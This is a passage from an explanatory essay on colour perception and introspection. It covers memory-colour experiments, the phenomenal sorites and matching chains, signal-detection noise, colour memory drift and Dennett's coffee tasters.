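Memory may also affect colour judgements. In 2006, Thorsten Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust the colour of fruit images until the fruit looked grey. People went past grey and made a banana slightly blue. Hansen's team inferred that knowing bananas are yellow makes a grey one look yellowish, and that people added blue to cancel the yellow. The average shift was 8 per cent of the fruit's typical colour, and the largest was 13 per cent. A 2008 follow-up found an effect of 22 per cent for photographs of bananas.

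Valenti and Firestone (2019), in *Finding the "odd one out"*, doubted that the bananas looked yellow. They used four images from an earlier online experiment: a grey disk, a grey banana, a bluish disk and a bluish banana. The blue was the shade people had produced when asked to make a banana grey. They showed three of the images at a time and asked which was a slightly different colour from the other two.

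If Hansen's team is right, the bluish banana should look grey, because the yellow that the mind adds cancels the blue. Disks have no usual colour, so the grey disk should look grey and the bluish disk bluish. Of the three, the bluish disk should then be the odd one out. If the mind adds no yellow to bananas, the banana should look bluish too, and the grey disk should be the odd one out.

Of 148 people who gave the same answer on most of ten trials, 68.9 per cent chose the grey disk and 1.4 per cent chose the bluish disk. The rest chose the banana, probably because they saw no difference in colour and picked the odd shape.

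The other combinations work in the same way. In the following table, pure grey is 0, the bluish paint is −8, and the mind adds 8 units of yellow to a banana. (The unit is arbitrary.)

| Objects shown | Looks if the mind adds 8 to bananas | Expected odd one out | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey disk, bluish banana, bluish disk | 0, 0, −8 | Bluish disk | Grey disk (68.9%) |
| Bluish banana, grey disk, grey banana | 0, 0, 8 | Grey banana | Bluish banana (64.8%) |
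| Bluish disk, grey banana, grey disk | −8, 8, 0 | None | Bluish disk (69.6%) |
| Grey banana, bluish disk, bluish banana | 8, −8, 0 | None | Grey banana (68.9%) |

In every case, people chose as if bananas and disks of the same colour looked alike. To check whether people were attending to small areas of colour and ignoring the fruit, Valenti and Firestone recruited 250 more and asked them after each choice where the bananas had been. The pattern was the same, and slightly clearer.

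If the mind adds only 2 units, the looks in the first combination are 0, −6 and −8, and the grey disk is the odd one out, as people said. The same holds for the other three combinations, and for any addition smaller than 4. At exactly 4, half of the full effect, the bluish banana would look midway between the two disks, so people should choose the disks equally often. But they chose the grey disk about fifty times as often as the bluish one. The choices therefore rule out an effect as large as the adjustments suggested, and anything near half as large, but they leave room for a faint tint. Valenti and Firestone do not claim that knowledge can never affect how colours look.

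They also have an explanation for the adjustments. "Grey" covers many shades, some of them slightly blue. A person who wants to be sure that no yellow remains in a banana may go a little too far towards blue and still be happy to call the result grey. In the terms used here, adjusting a banana until it is grey is classifying, since the person has to apply a general standard of greyness. Finding the odd one out among three visible objects is comparing. People could apply the standard differently to bananas and disks although bananas and disks of the same colour look exactly alike to them. (The adjustments and the choices also came from different people, so nobody has shown that any one person's answers disagree.)

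Valenti and Firestone applied similar logic to an older finding that people match an orange-red heart with a redder colour than they choose for other shapes. In their version, 363 people adjusted a shape's background until it matched the shape. Participants set a rectangular background 1.39 degrees of hue towards red for a rectangle and 2.84 degrees for a heart, which repeats the older result.

If hearts really look redder, a heart-shaped background should look redder too. A heart on that background should then need no extra red, because the two effects cancel, and a rectangle on it should need less red than a rectangle on a rectangle. But people added 2.41 degrees for the heart and 2.32 for the rectangle, both more than the 1.39 they added for a rectangle on a rectangle. A habit of answering "redder" whenever there is a heart in the picture would explain this. When the experimenters repeated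 the study and asked people what it was about, several described the hypothesis almost exactly.

Defenders of memory colour had answered some doubts before these experiments. In *Memory colours affect colour appearance*, Witzel, Olkkonen and Gegenfurtner (2016) argue that their research avoids the pitfalls that Firestone and Brian Scholl had found in similar work. They also offer a Bayesian model in which vision combines the incoming signal with an expectation based on past experience, so the expectation should matter most when the signal is weak. This may help explain why a clearly visible grey banana looks grey, but it doesn't remove the doubts about the large effects measured with such bananas.

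*Top-down knowledge can affect perception when the input is ambiguous* looks for an effect of memory colour in ambiguous images. Its abstract describes the earlier evidence as inconclusive, citing flawed methods, failed replications and very small effects. Other researchers have used tasks that don't ask people how anything looks. In one, people had to find a change between two flickering images, and they found familiar objects faster when the colours were unnatural. This suggests that knowledge of typical colours guides attention, but a purple banana could attract attention without looking any yellower than it is.

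Part of the case against memory colour relies on introspection. Valenti and Firestone argue that if a grey banana looked 22 per cent as yellow as a real one, anyone would notice at a glance, but grey bananas plainly look grey. This is a good argument only if people can tell, at least roughly, how a banana looks to them.

### What the mismatches could mean

A patch may have two looks at once, one for its paint and one for the light on it. Similarly, a voice from the far end of a hall can sound faint without sounding like a whisper. On this view, A looks dark and well lit, and B looks light and dimly lit. A viewer who finds the shadow very dark, and also finds A darker than B, is right about both and makes no error about their experience. The mistake is to try to fit both answers on a single scale. This view explains the failed matches well, since a patch in a different light can be made to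 match in one respect but not in both.

How a patch looks may instead change with the question. It could look different when someone is looking for the colour of the light than when they are thinking about paper, much as A and B occasionally switch to looking alike. Each answer could then be true when given, even if answers from different moments are inconsistent. To distinguish this from a patch having two looks at once, experimenters could briefly show a patchwork and ask about either the paint or the light, sometimes before the display and sometimes just after it. If both looks were there all along, people should answer late questions nearly as well as early ones, apart from some forgetting. If the question produces the look, late questions should be much harder.

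*Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* (2026) partly carries out such a test. Participants saw computer-drawn dragons one after another, separated by brief black screens, and had to find the one that differed, either in its paint or in the light reaching the eye. This measures sensitivity to each separately, without asking anyone to describe a look. If the title is right that perceiving paint requires attention, a patch in the corner of one's eye may not have both looks, but the attended patches in the matching experiments still could.

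A radical possibility is that there is no fact about how a patch looks beyond the answers a person is disposed to give. Daniel Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), treats what people say about their experience as data for a theory of the brain. Such a theory may show that different brain processes produce the answers to different questions, without drawing on a shared inner picture. It would then make little sense to ask whether introspection gets the look right, because there would be no further look for the answers to match.

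The instruction effects give this view little support, because people can answer two different questions differently without contradicting themselves. Better evidence would be a single question, such as "which looks darker?", whose answer changed with something trivial, like the order in which the experimenter mentioned the patches. The viewer would have to understand the question in the same way and attend to the same things each time, and neither answer could have a better claim to be right. Even then, someone who believes in looks could say that one of the answers was mistaken, or that the look had changed. The choice between these accounts would depend partly on which most simply explained everything else people say and do.

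## Chains of matching patches

If each patch has one fixed look, judgements about which of two patches looks darker can all be true unless they run in a circle. Judgements that two patches look the same conflict more easily. Someone choosing paint may find that chip 1 looks the same beige as chip 2, and chip 2 the same as chip 3, but that chips 1 and 3 look different side by side. With enough chips, each matching the next, the row could run from red to yellow. This is a matching chain, and philosophers call the puzzle it creates the phenomenal sorites, after an ancient Greek argument about a heap (*soros*) that loses one grain at a time.

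### Deriving the contradiction

A chain in which each patch matches the next but the first doesn't match the last isn't contradictory. Dzhafarov and Perry (2014), in *Perceptual matching and sorites*, describe a computer program that prints "they match" whenever two numbers differ by less than 0.01. It matches 1 with 1.004, 1.004 with 1.008, and 1.008 with 1.012, but not 1 with 1.012. If people compare paint with a similar tolerance, their matching chains need no further explanation.

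The chain becomes puzzling when the judgements are about looks, and "looks the same" means "has the same look". The derivation uses four premises:

1. When the viewer judges that two patches look the same, or look different, the judgement is true.
2. Two patches look the same if and only if the look of one is identical to the look of the other.
3. Each patch keeps one look throughout the comparisons.
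4. The viewer judges that patches 1 and 2 look the same, that 2 and 3 look the same, and that 1 and 3 look different.

It follows that patches 1 and 2 have an identical look, and so do patches 2 and 3. Patch 2 has the same look in both comparisons, and identity is transitive (if a is b and b is c, then a is c), so patches 1 and 3 also have an identical look and therefore look the same. But the viewer judged that they look different, and that judgement is assumed to be true, so at least one premise must be false.

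Any chain of patches in which neighbours look the same but the ends look different contains a chain of three with the same property. If patch 17 is the first in the row that looks different from patch 1, then patch 16 looks the same as both. Speaks (2009), in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*, points out that people who find the long chain obviously possible may be less sure about the short one.

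The patches in a chain can all be painted the same colour. Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, mention a display in which a strip of uniform grey lies between a lighter strip and a darker one. The grey looks darker on the side next to the lighter strip. If the grey strip is divided into narrow enough slices, each should match its neighbour, although the slices at the two ends look different.

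### Doing without looks

Some philosophers have concluded that there are no looks of the kind the derivation assumes. Armstrong, the critic of infallibility, reached this conclusion in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), using three samples of cloth instead of patches. He was arguing against the theory that seeing a cloth involves an inner "sensory item" with exactly the colour the cloth seems to have. On that theory, the items for the first and second cloths would be identical in colour, as would the items for the second and third, but the items for the first and third would not.

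In 1975 the British philosopher Michael Dummett took the puzzle further with the example of a pointer that moves too slowly for anyone to see it move. After three seconds it still seems to be where it started. After four seconds it has plainly left its starting place, yet its position does not look any different from its position at three seconds. Dummett suspected that even a description of how this looks contradicts itself, and concluded that the idea of a quality that depends only on how a thing looks is incoherent.

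Hilary Putnam revived the argument in 1999 with a row of a hundred cards that run from white to deep pink, in which each card looks the same as the next. Cards 1 and 2 therefore share a look, and so do cards 2 and 3. If these two looks differ, card 2 looks two ways at once. If they are identical, repeating the reasoning down the row implies that card 100 looks the same as card 1.

These arguments assume without justification that the viewer's judgements are true and that the look of the middle item doesn't change. Someone who believes in looks can reasonably reject either assumption, because looks were introduced partly to explain why one object can appear different on different occasions.

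### Whether the middle patch changes its look

Frank Jackson and R. J. Pinkerton replied to Armstrong in 1973 that patch 2 may look different beside patch 1 than it does beside patch 3. Howard Robinson had made the point a year earlier, as Farkas notes in *Indiscriminability and the Sameness of Appearance* (2006). Diana Raffman also holds that a patch's appearance depends on what the viewer compares it with. On this view, all three of the viewer's judgements can be true, because patch 2 need not look the same in both comparisons.

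The checker-shadow illusion shows that surroundings can change how a patch looks. But for patch 2 to match both of its neighbours exactly, as the solution requires, it would have to look more like whichever one is beside it. Contrast usually makes neighbouring patches look more different. Surroundings do sometimes make patches look more alike, mostly in fine patterns, but it would be surprising if the change were always exactly the required amount.

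When all three patches are laid out together, patch 2 seems to have a single look. Fantl and Howell (2003), in *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens*, doubt that this helps, because people still attend to one pair at a time and a shift of attention may change how patch 2 looks. If a viewer did take in all three at once, patch 2 would have to look two ways at the same time, which Fantl and Howell think is incoherent.

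Farkas describes a series of thirty patches that a viewer sees one at a time. The viewer judges each patch to look the same as the one before, yet the first looks blue and the last looks purple. Each patch appears only once, so it can't look one way in one comparison and another way in the next. At least one judgement of sameness must therefore be false. Farkas explains the mistake by saying that the exact shade of a patch fades from memory once the patch is gone, an explanation that does not apply to patches seen side by side.

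### A chain with noise

Premise 4 assumes that the viewer gives one fixed answer about each pair, but people don't do this with very similar patches. The eye and brain add random variation, which vision scientists call noise, so a pair can look the same on one trial and different on the next.

Suppose each glance at a patch gives the visual system a reading of how dark it is, and repeated readings of the same patch vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Suppose also that the average readings of neighbouring patches in the chain differ by 0.3 units, a distance researchers call d′ ("d-prime"). An experimenter shows two patches and asks which is darker, and the viewer picks the one with the higher reading. The difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √2, so the viewer is correct with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal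 curve to the left of x.

For neighbours, the chance is Φ(0.21), or about 58 per cent. For patches ten steps apart, d′ is 3 and the chance is Φ(2.12), or about 98 per cent.

The experimenter could instead ask whether the patches are the same or different. The viewer then needs a criterion, because two readings are almost never exactly equal. The table compares a cautious viewer, who says "different" only when the readings are more than 2 units apart, with a bold viewer, who needs a gap of only 1 unit.

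| Steps apart | Orders the pair correctly | Cautious viewer says "different" | Bold viewer says "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 50% (a guess) | 16% | 48% |
| 1 | 58% | 17% | 49% |
| 4 | 80% | 30% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 76% | 92% |

The two viewers have equally good eyes, but the bold one calls identical patches different almost half the time. This is a problem for one of Raffman's definitions, which Farkas quotes and which counts patches as indiscriminable in a context only if people *always* judge them the same there. By that definition, a patch would be discriminable from an exact copy of itself.

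Vision scientists instead use a cut-off to define "indiscriminable". If two patches count as indiscriminable when observers order them correctly less than 75 per cent of the time, patch 1 is indiscriminable from patches 2, 3 and 4 but not from patch 5, so the row is a matching chain. If the cut-off is 55 per cent, even neighbouring patches are discriminable and this row isn't a chain, though one with finer steps would be.

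Whether neighbouring patches count as distinguishable also depends on the number of trials. If the experimenter requires a score that guessing would produce less than one time in twenty, the viewer needs at least 15 correct answers out of 20, and a viewer comparing neighbours would get that many only about one time in ten. With 100 trials the viewer would pass about half the time, and with 1,000 almost certainly. Looking repeatedly helps in the same way. If the noise in separate glances is independent, averaging 100 readings of each patch cuts the noise to a tenth, and neighbours become as easy to order as patches ten steps apart are at a single glance.

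Whether two patches are indiscriminable therefore depends on the task, the cut-off and the number of trials. This removes the paradox for anyone who meant "looks the same" to report the result of a discrimination test, because patches can count as the same on such a test without being identical. It does not settle how the patches look, because the readings in the model are states of the visual system, and the arithmetic does not imply that a patch's look changes whenever its reading does.

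Morrison, in *Triangulating How Things Look*, thinks neighbouring patches in the chain look slightly different, so a viewer who says after one glance that they look the same is wrong. Visual experience flickers slightly all the time, as people can notice by closing their eyes and attending to the colours they see, yet an evenly painted wall does not seem to change colour. Morrison infers that whether two things look the same depends on how our experiences of them fluctuate over time.

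### Checking a match with a third patch

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman had proposed a way to discover such differences. He accepted that matching is not transitive, so he did not equate it with sameness of look. On his account, two colour qualities are the same only if they match all the same qualities. If patch 3 matches patch 2 but not patch 1, then patches 1 and 2 differ in look, however alike they seem. Sameness of look is then transitive, because "matches all the same things" is transitive even when "matches" is not.

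The drawback is that nobody can tell that two looks are the same just by seeing both. The view also implies that people can detect implausibly small differences. In Dummett's objection, as Morrison retells it, someone can't distinguish places less than a millimetre apart. Two points are a nanometre apart, and a third is just over a millimetre from one and just under a millimetre from the other. By comparing both points with the third, this person could discover a difference of one nanometre.

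In the example with a 75 per cent cut-off, noise explains why patch 5 doesn't help the viewer tell patch 1 from patch 2. Patch 5 is discriminable from patch 1 but not from patch 2, and to find that out the viewer has to tell a success rate of 80 per cent from one of 74. For that gap to be twice its standard error takes about 340 trials with each patch, or nearly 700 in all. Comparing patches 1 and 2 directly would show the difference, by the same standard, in about 140 trials.

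Morrison concludes that whatever time limit we set, some pairs are so similar that no one can reliably discover within it whether they look the same. (Morrison adds that the objection might not apply to Goodman's own version, which is about the qualities of experiences, because noise may not obstruct access to those.) People can still be reliable about most everyday comparisons, since two cushions or two cars usually differ by many times the noise.

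### Experiments on real chains

Claims about chains often rest on thought experiments. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce imagined 401 cups of coffee, each with slightly more sugar than the last, and called it evident that a drinker would be indifferent between neighbours. Dzhafarov and Perry looked for a real chain, but not one of colours.

Three students, one of them Perry, saw three circles on a screen, each with a movable dot. They moved the dot in one circle until its position seemed to match the dot in another, then set the third dot to match the one they had just moved, and continued round the three circles many times. The computer displaced the dot at random before each adjustment so that a student could not leave it alone. If matching were non-transitive in the way the puzzle requires, the settings should have drifted in one direction with repeated trips round the circles. They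 did shift, but as often one way as the other. Earlier experiments that went back and forth between two circles, two flower-like shapes or two lines gave the same result.

Dzhafarov and Perry conclude that there is no empirical evidence of matching chains. Their conclusion depends heavily on how they define a match: the centre of the settings a person makes for a given item or, in a which-is-greater task, the point at which answers split evenly. Under this definition each patch has just one match, and neighbours in the noisy row do not match at all, because the answers split at 58 per cent rather than 50. The experiments are good evidence that people's best matches are transitive, but they don't show that someone who glances at three chips in a shop will never call two pairs the same and the third pair different.

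### Continuous change

Fara (2001), in *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*, published under the name Delia Graff, also denies that experience reveals any chains of matching patches. Fara resists them because if two things look the same and one looks red, the other must look red too. Applied thirty times along a chain from red to yellow, this principle would imply that the yellow patch looks red.

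The usual argument for chains of matching patches starts from the fact that people can't see very small differences. Fara replies that this could mean two things. It could mean that an object always looks unchanged when it changes by less than some amount. But then people would never see a still object as moving, and still things sometimes appear to quiver. Or it could mean that no experience presents a change smaller than some amount. In that case, the look of a row might stay constant for several patches and then jump. The patches on either side of the jump would look different, so the row would not be a matching chain.

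A supporter of chains can argue that because a smooth gradient doesn't seem to jump, a narrow enough strip of it must look uniform. Fara disagrees. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Tolerance and Continuity* (2009), Fara says a change looks continuous if, for any amount of colour change, a narrow enough strip looks to change by less than that amount. For example, if a gradient goes evenly through 100 shades in 100 centimetres, a strip less than a centimetre wide changes by less than one shade, and a strip less than a millimetre wide changes by less than a tenth of a shade, but no strip is uniform.

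Fara also uses clocks to argue that people perceive the hour hand's tiny movements but fail to notice them. In twenty seconds the hour hand turns by a sixth of a degree, and it looks still. If it looks still because no one can see so small a movement, the second hand should also look still for the thirty-sixth of a second it takes to turn that far. But a sweeping second hand appears to move continuously.

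Phillips, in *Indiscriminability and Experience of Change*, objects that this argument sets no limit on what people can see. It works equally well for a millionth of a degree, yet microscopes don't just help us notice what was already visible. Phillips blames the assumption that an experience of motion consists of brief still frames, each showing the hand in one place. An experience may present motion over half a second without presenting a definite movement in every tiny part of that time. Phillips also distinguishes change over time from variation across space. A row of patches varies across space, so a conclusion about clock hands may not apply to it.

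Chuard and Corry try to restore the first reading of limited eyesight by restricting it to normal causes. They suggest that a small enough change in an object can't produce any change in experience in the normal way, although illusions may still occur. This runs into the original difficulty, because if no step along a row changes the experience at all, the experience at the end is the same as the one at the beginning. So they need "no change in experience" to mean something looser than "an identical experience".

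They are more convincing when they limit what Fara has shown. Only one pair of neighbours in the row of thirty has to look different for the yellow patch not to look red. Patches 5, 6 and 7 may still form a chain of their own, and since all three look red, nothing absurd follows if they do. Rafael De Clercq and Leon Horsten, in *Perceptual indiscriminability*, defend an older proof by Crispin Wright that matching is non-transitive, arguing that Fara misunderstood one of its assumptions.

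### Looser kinds of sameness

In *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, Deutsch (2005) takes the chain at face value and concludes that having the same phenomenal character (the same felt quality) is not transitive. This conflicts with some versions of intentionalism, the view that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it represents the world. Drawing on Farkas's account, one could reply that if "the same character" means sharing a single quality, it must be transitive, so anyone who denies this either doesn't believe in such qualities or is talking about a looser relation, such as being very similar.

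Benj Hellie proposed an account of the looser relation in 2005. Hellie holds that noise makes colour perception inexact, so a look does not pick out one precise shade. For illustration, suppose patch 1 looks to be somewhere from 40 to 44 on a scale of greys, patch 2 from 43 to 47, and patch 3 from 46 to 50. Neighbouring ranges overlap, so neighbouring patches do not look distinct. The ranges for 1 and 3 don't overlap, so those patches do look distinct. All three looks are different, but the viewer can say without contradiction that neighbours don't look distinct. Any mistake lies in going on to say that they look exactly the same. Pelling (2008), in *Exactness, inexactness, and the non-transitivity of perceptual indiscriminability*, also thinks that matching is non-transitive but finds Hellie's case inconclusive, because Hellie has not shown that colour perception is inexact.

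### Errors about sameness

If looks are precise and stay constant, at least one judgement in the chain is false. Eugene Mills defended this kind of fallibility in 2002, and Fantl and Howell support it with an old example. Someone glances at a speckled hen in good light and sees all the speckles on its near side, but can't say how many there are. Supposing that looks change doesn't solve this case, because even if the image changes when the person starts to count, they didn't know how many speckles it had at first.

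Fantl and Howell then imagine a row of hen pictures in which the number of speckles rises from 30 to 50. People would miss the difference between neighbours but see the difference between the ends, and no one would infer that the pictures produce no visual images. Fantl and Howell treat colours the same way, and distinguish two senses in which experiences can "seem the same". Experiences can have the same felt quality, which is a transitive relation, or the person may be unable to tell them apart, which is not.

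The comparison with the hen is imperfect. It is easy to understand how someone could miss one speckle in forty, because there is too much to take in. A plain grey patch has no such detail, so it is less clear how someone looking for a difference between two patches in full view could miss it. Noise partly explains this, because even a simple difference is hard to detect when random variation is more than three times as large.

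Philippe Chuard raised a more general objection in 2010, arguing that fallibilists can explain away every apparent chain only by claiming that human colour discrimination has no limits, when there is good reason to think it does. A fallibilist could answer that only some neighbours need to look different. If a thousand patches produced just fifty looks, 49 pairs of neighbours would look different and the other 950 would look identical. But then people should be better at telling some neighbours apart than others, always at the same places in the row, unless noise blurred the boundaries. Under the model above, all neighbours are equally hard to tell apart, so careful measurements could distinguish that model from this answer.

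### The order of viewing

Judgements along a row also depend on the order in which people see the patches. Raffman ran an experiment with the colour vision researchers Angela Brown and Del Lindsey in which ordinary speakers applied colour words along a series. The patches and the lighting stayed the same, but the answers changed with the order. Sometimes people kept using their first word past the point where they would otherwise have dropped it, an effect called hysteresis. At other times they switched early, which is called enhanced contrast.

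*Vagueness and Order Effects in Color Categorization* describes two studies with coloured squares between green and blue, and between yellow and orange. The researchers looked for hysteresis, a tendency to keep using the first colour name for longer, and found the reverse. People moving from green towards blue stopped calling the squares green sooner than expected, both when they chose between two colour names and when they answered yes or no about one. The effect did not appear when they matched colours instead of naming them.

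This matters for the view that the way patches look changes as people move along a row. If the squares had come to look bluer, the matches should probably have shifted as well. More likely, people changed how they applied the words, so the effect would be on classifying rather than comparing. But a single failure to find an effect in matching is weak evidence, and neither experiment asked people whether neighbouring patches looked the same.

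### What a wrong comparison implies about one look

Suppose the fallibilists are right that someone who says patches 4 and 5 look the same is mistaken. It may seem to follow that the person is also wrong about how one of the patches looks, because anyone who knew exactly how each patch looked would seem to have all the information needed to see that they look different.

But comparing two looks is a further step after judging each one, and it can go wrong on its own. Noise might arise when the brain compares the looks. The looks would then be steady and slightly different, and the viewer could correctly judge of each that it is like this, yet miss the difference. Noise might instead arise earlier, so that the looks themselves fluctuate. The viewer could then be right about both looks at a given moment and wrong only about which patch is usually darker. Either way, the viewer orders neighbouring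 patches correctly 58 per cent of the time, so we can't tell from the score where the noise arises. Papineau's theory also casts doubt on the assumption that adjacent patches always produce two separate colour responses.

People may instead register looks only roughly, and "like this" may cover a range of shades wide enough to include both patches. Their judgements of single looks would then be true but imprecise. Timothy Williamson has used series of tiny changes to argue for the stronger claim that a person can be in a state without being in a position to know it. His argument relies on a principle about what knowledge requires, which a chain of matching patches alone doesn't supply.

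## Comparing a colour with a remembered one

The patches in a matching chain are usually in view together. A successive comparison, in which a person compares a patch in view with one they remember, is harder. An example is choosing paint to match a cushion left at home.

The person looks at the cushion and stores something about its colour, which psychologists call encoding. They then have to retain that record until they reach the shop, retrieve it, and compare it with how a paint chip looks now. Any of these steps can go wrong. The person may have stored only "dark orange", which fits hundreds of chips. The record may fade or drift on the way, or the person may recall the orange of a different cushion. Even someone with a good memory may accept a match too easily.

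The light in the shop may also differ from the light at home, so the person has to decide whether to match the paint itself or how it looked. Most of the experiments below keep the light and surroundings the same, so a patch that is physically the same as the first should also look the same.

### What a delay costs

People can tell apart well over a million colours seen side by side. But Papineau reports that when people see surfaces at separate times, most can reliably judge only a few dozen colours to be the same or different. The cited source is a 1955 experiment by Hamwi and Landis, and Hedrich summarises its design in a table of colour-memory studies in *Human colour perception*. Twelve people studied ten colour chips, then tried to find them among 672 or 168 chips after 15 minutes, 24 hours and 65 hours. They did worst with green and greenish blue, and tended to remember colours as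 blacker than they were.

An experiment with ten chips can't directly count how many colours people can tell apart from memory, so the figure of a few dozen must be an extrapolation. For example, if people's choices for each chip typically spread over 20 neighbouring chips, the full set of 672 would contain about 34 groups that they could reliably distinguish. This estimate would depend heavily on the spread, and therefore on the delay, which was always at least 15 minutes.

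Shorter delays impair colour comparison less. Keiji Uchikawa and Mitsuo Ikeda reported in 1981 that people are worse at telling wavelengths of light apart when they see them one after the other. In *Short-Term Memory Affects Color Perception in Context*, Olkkonen and Allred (2014) measured this loss for greens. Eight people saw two patches for half a second each, either together or two seconds apart, and said which looked bluer. With the delay, the patches had to differ by about 1.6 times as much for people to be equally accurate.

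In the row of noisy patches described earlier, a viewer who sees two neighbours together orders them correctly 58 per cent of the time. If the same loss applied there, a two-second gap between the patches would lower that figure to about 55 per cent. For patches ten steps apart, it would fall from 98 to about 91 per cent.

If the loss were equally large for hue, saturation and lightness, the number of distinguishable colours would fall by a factor of 1.6 cubed, or about four. A million colours would become about 250,000, which is still thousands of times more than a few dozen. This is only a rough comparison, because Olkkonen and Allred tested hue alone and used the same three greens for hours, so people could have learned them. But it suggests that the low figure owes much to long delays and to the difficulty of searching hundreds of chips. (Papineau suggests another reason, which is that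 people may not have a million different responses to single colours to remember in the first place.)

### Which way remembered colours drift

Memory can also shift a colour in a particular direction. In 1957, Newhall, Burnham and Clark had three people adjust a mixture of coloured light to match each of 25 painted chips, either with the chip in view or five seconds after seeing it. According to Hedrich, the participants remembered the colours as more saturated and slightly lighter. Uchikawa found in 1983 that two people remembered most of seven colours as more saturated after three seconds. Bloj, Weiß and Gegenfurtner (2016), in *Bias effects of short- and long-term color memory for unique objects*, found that people also remembered the colours of their own belongings as more saturated.

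Other experiments in Hedrich's table don't fit the pattern of people remembering colours as more vivid and a little lighter. In a 1996 experiment, 24 people remembered some colours as more saturated and others as less saturated after a ten-minute delay. In a 1998 experiment with 100 people, participants tended to remember dark colours as darker and light ones as lighter.

One reason for the variety may be that people's memory of a colour depends on which other colours they have been looking at. Olkkonen, McCarthy and Allred (2014), in *The central tendency bias in color perception*, tested this with three overlapping sets of greens, one yellowish, one in the middle and one bluish. Eight people saw a green square, then another two seconds later, and said which was bluer or, in half the cases, yellower. Some greens belonged to two sets. When such a green was among the bluest in the set being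 shown, people tended to remember it as yellower than it was, and when it was among the yellowest, they tended to remember it as bluer.

This is a sensible way to use an unreliable memory. If someone's record of a green is vague, the average of the greens seen lately is useful evidence about what it was. The best guess is a weighted average:

remembered hue = w × record + (1 − w) × average of the set

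Here w is the variance of the hues in the set divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the record. So the noisier the record, the more weight the average gets. One of the shared greens had a hue angle (position on the colour circle) of 138 degrees; smaller angles are yellower and larger ones bluer. This green appeared in one set centred on 132 degrees and another centred on 150, each with a variance of 72. For illustration, the table gives the hue a person would remember on average if the noise had a standard deviation of 4 or 8 degrees.

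| Set in which the green of 138 appears | Noise of 4 degrees | Noise of 8 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Yellower set (average 132) | 136.9 | 135.2 |
| Bluer set (average 150) | 140.2 | 143.6 |

Olkkonen and colleagues then varied the delay with a new group of nine people. The pull towards the average was absent after 0.4 seconds and grew at two and four seconds, as the formula predicts if records get noisier with time. The evidence that the records did get noisier was weaker, because people became only slightly worse at telling the greens apart. The pull also grew when the delay stayed at two seconds but the first square had more speckles of different hues. This suggests that the pull depends on uncertainty in general, of which forgetting is only one source.

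A different pull appears when people see colours from the whole circle. Bae, Olkkonen and colleagues (2015), in *Why Some Colors Appear More Memorable Than Others*, showed three people a coloured square for a tenth of a second, left the screen blank for 0.9 seconds, and then displayed a ring of 180 hues on which they clicked the one they remembered. Eight other people chose from the ring while the square was still in view. The average answer for a given hue was off by 5.61 degrees with the delay and by 2.84 without it. (Neighbouring hues on the ring were two degrees apart.)

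One further group had named each hue, and another had picked the best example of each colour word. Bae and colleagues found that people matching the squares gave answers shifted away from the boundaries between colour words and towards the best examples. For instance, they would tend to match a green close to the border with blue to a greener hue. The researchers propose that people store both an estimate of the hue and a category such as "green", and combine the two when they answer. The estimate becomes less precise during a delay, so the category has more influence.

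The errors occurred even with the square in view, and Bae and colleagues think they probably begin in perception. But if a bluish green simply looked greener than it is, the same green on the ring would look greener too, as with Valenti and Firestone's heart-shaped backgrounds, and people would still choose the right hue. The category may instead affect what people keep in mind as their eyes move from the square to the ring, as Bae and colleagues also allow. In that case people could be right about how the square looks and still click on the wrong hue.

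Some apparent drift may come from the method of testing. Allred and Olkkonen had people match the colours of real objects after ten minutes, and found that both the average error and the scatter increased. They could explain these errors by treating memory as a noisy but unbiased version of perception, with people's answers limited to the samples available. For example, if an object matches the most vivid red sample, any mistake about its vividness must be towards a duller red, even if the person's memory is equally likely to err in either direction.

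### Changes too slow to notice

People can also fail to compare the present with the past when nothing interrupts their view. In 2000, Daniel Simons, Steven Franconeri and Rodger Reimer reported experiments with pictures in which something, such as the colour of an object, changed gradually over several seconds. People often missed the change, although they would easily have seen it if it had happened all at once.

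Someone who misses a slow change may never have stored the original colour, perhaps because they were attending to something else. Or they may have stored it and then updated the memory as the picture changed, so that the present colour always matched the most recent memory. The colours would then form a matching chain over time, like Farkas's series of patches from blue to purple.

An experimenter could investigate this by stopping the picture and asking the viewer to match the object's present colour. A viewer who matches the new colour but insists that the object has looked the same throughout is probably right about how it looks now and wrong about whether its look has changed. This is still an error about experience, although one of comparison. If the viewer instead chooses the old colour while the new one is in full view, that would be some reason to think that the object's look had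 not changed with the picture, or that the viewer was misjudging how it looked now.

### Two coffee tasters

A person's experience could change over years without the person noticing, and it may then be unclear what has changed. *Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) illustrates this with two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the flavour of Maxwell House coffee constant. Both loved the coffee when they started, and neither likes it now. Chase says that it tastes the same to him as it did six years ago, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards are the same and he would still love the old taste, but that the coffee no longer tastes that way to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the way he analyses tastes.

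Either man could be wrong. The coffee may have come to taste different to Chase so gradually that he never noticed, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have changed without his knowing it, so that he misremembers how good the coffee used to taste. Dennett compares this with visiting a childhood classroom and finding the desks much smaller than one remembers. Someone who remembers a desk's size relative to their own body will, after growing, remember it as too big. Each man could also be partly right, if both the taste and his standards changed somewhat.

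Dennett thinks the two men know that their reaction to the coffee has changed, but without tests they are only guessing why. If Chase can't recognise the same coffee in a blind tasting a few minutes later, there is little reason to trust his memory over six years. If he does very well, and knows a lot about coffee, his story becomes more plausible. Such tests can favour one extreme over the other, but it would be hard to use them to distinguish Chase's story from one in which the taste has shifted a little and his standards have changed slightly less than he thinks.

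The example also applies to colour. Someone who has stopped liking the green of their bedroom walls may be tired of that green, or it may look duller than it used to because their eyes have aged. They could easily believe the wrong explanation, and comparing the wall with the original tin of paint would not help, because aged eyes would change how both look.

### Waking to red grass

The tasters' changes are gradual and could be a mixture. Dennett also considers a sudden and complete change, in which a person wakes up to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow, while nobody else notices anything unusual. It seems obvious that the person's colour experiences have switched overnight. Philosophers had thought this case better than the older question of whether two people see the same colours, because one person has both experiences and can compare them.

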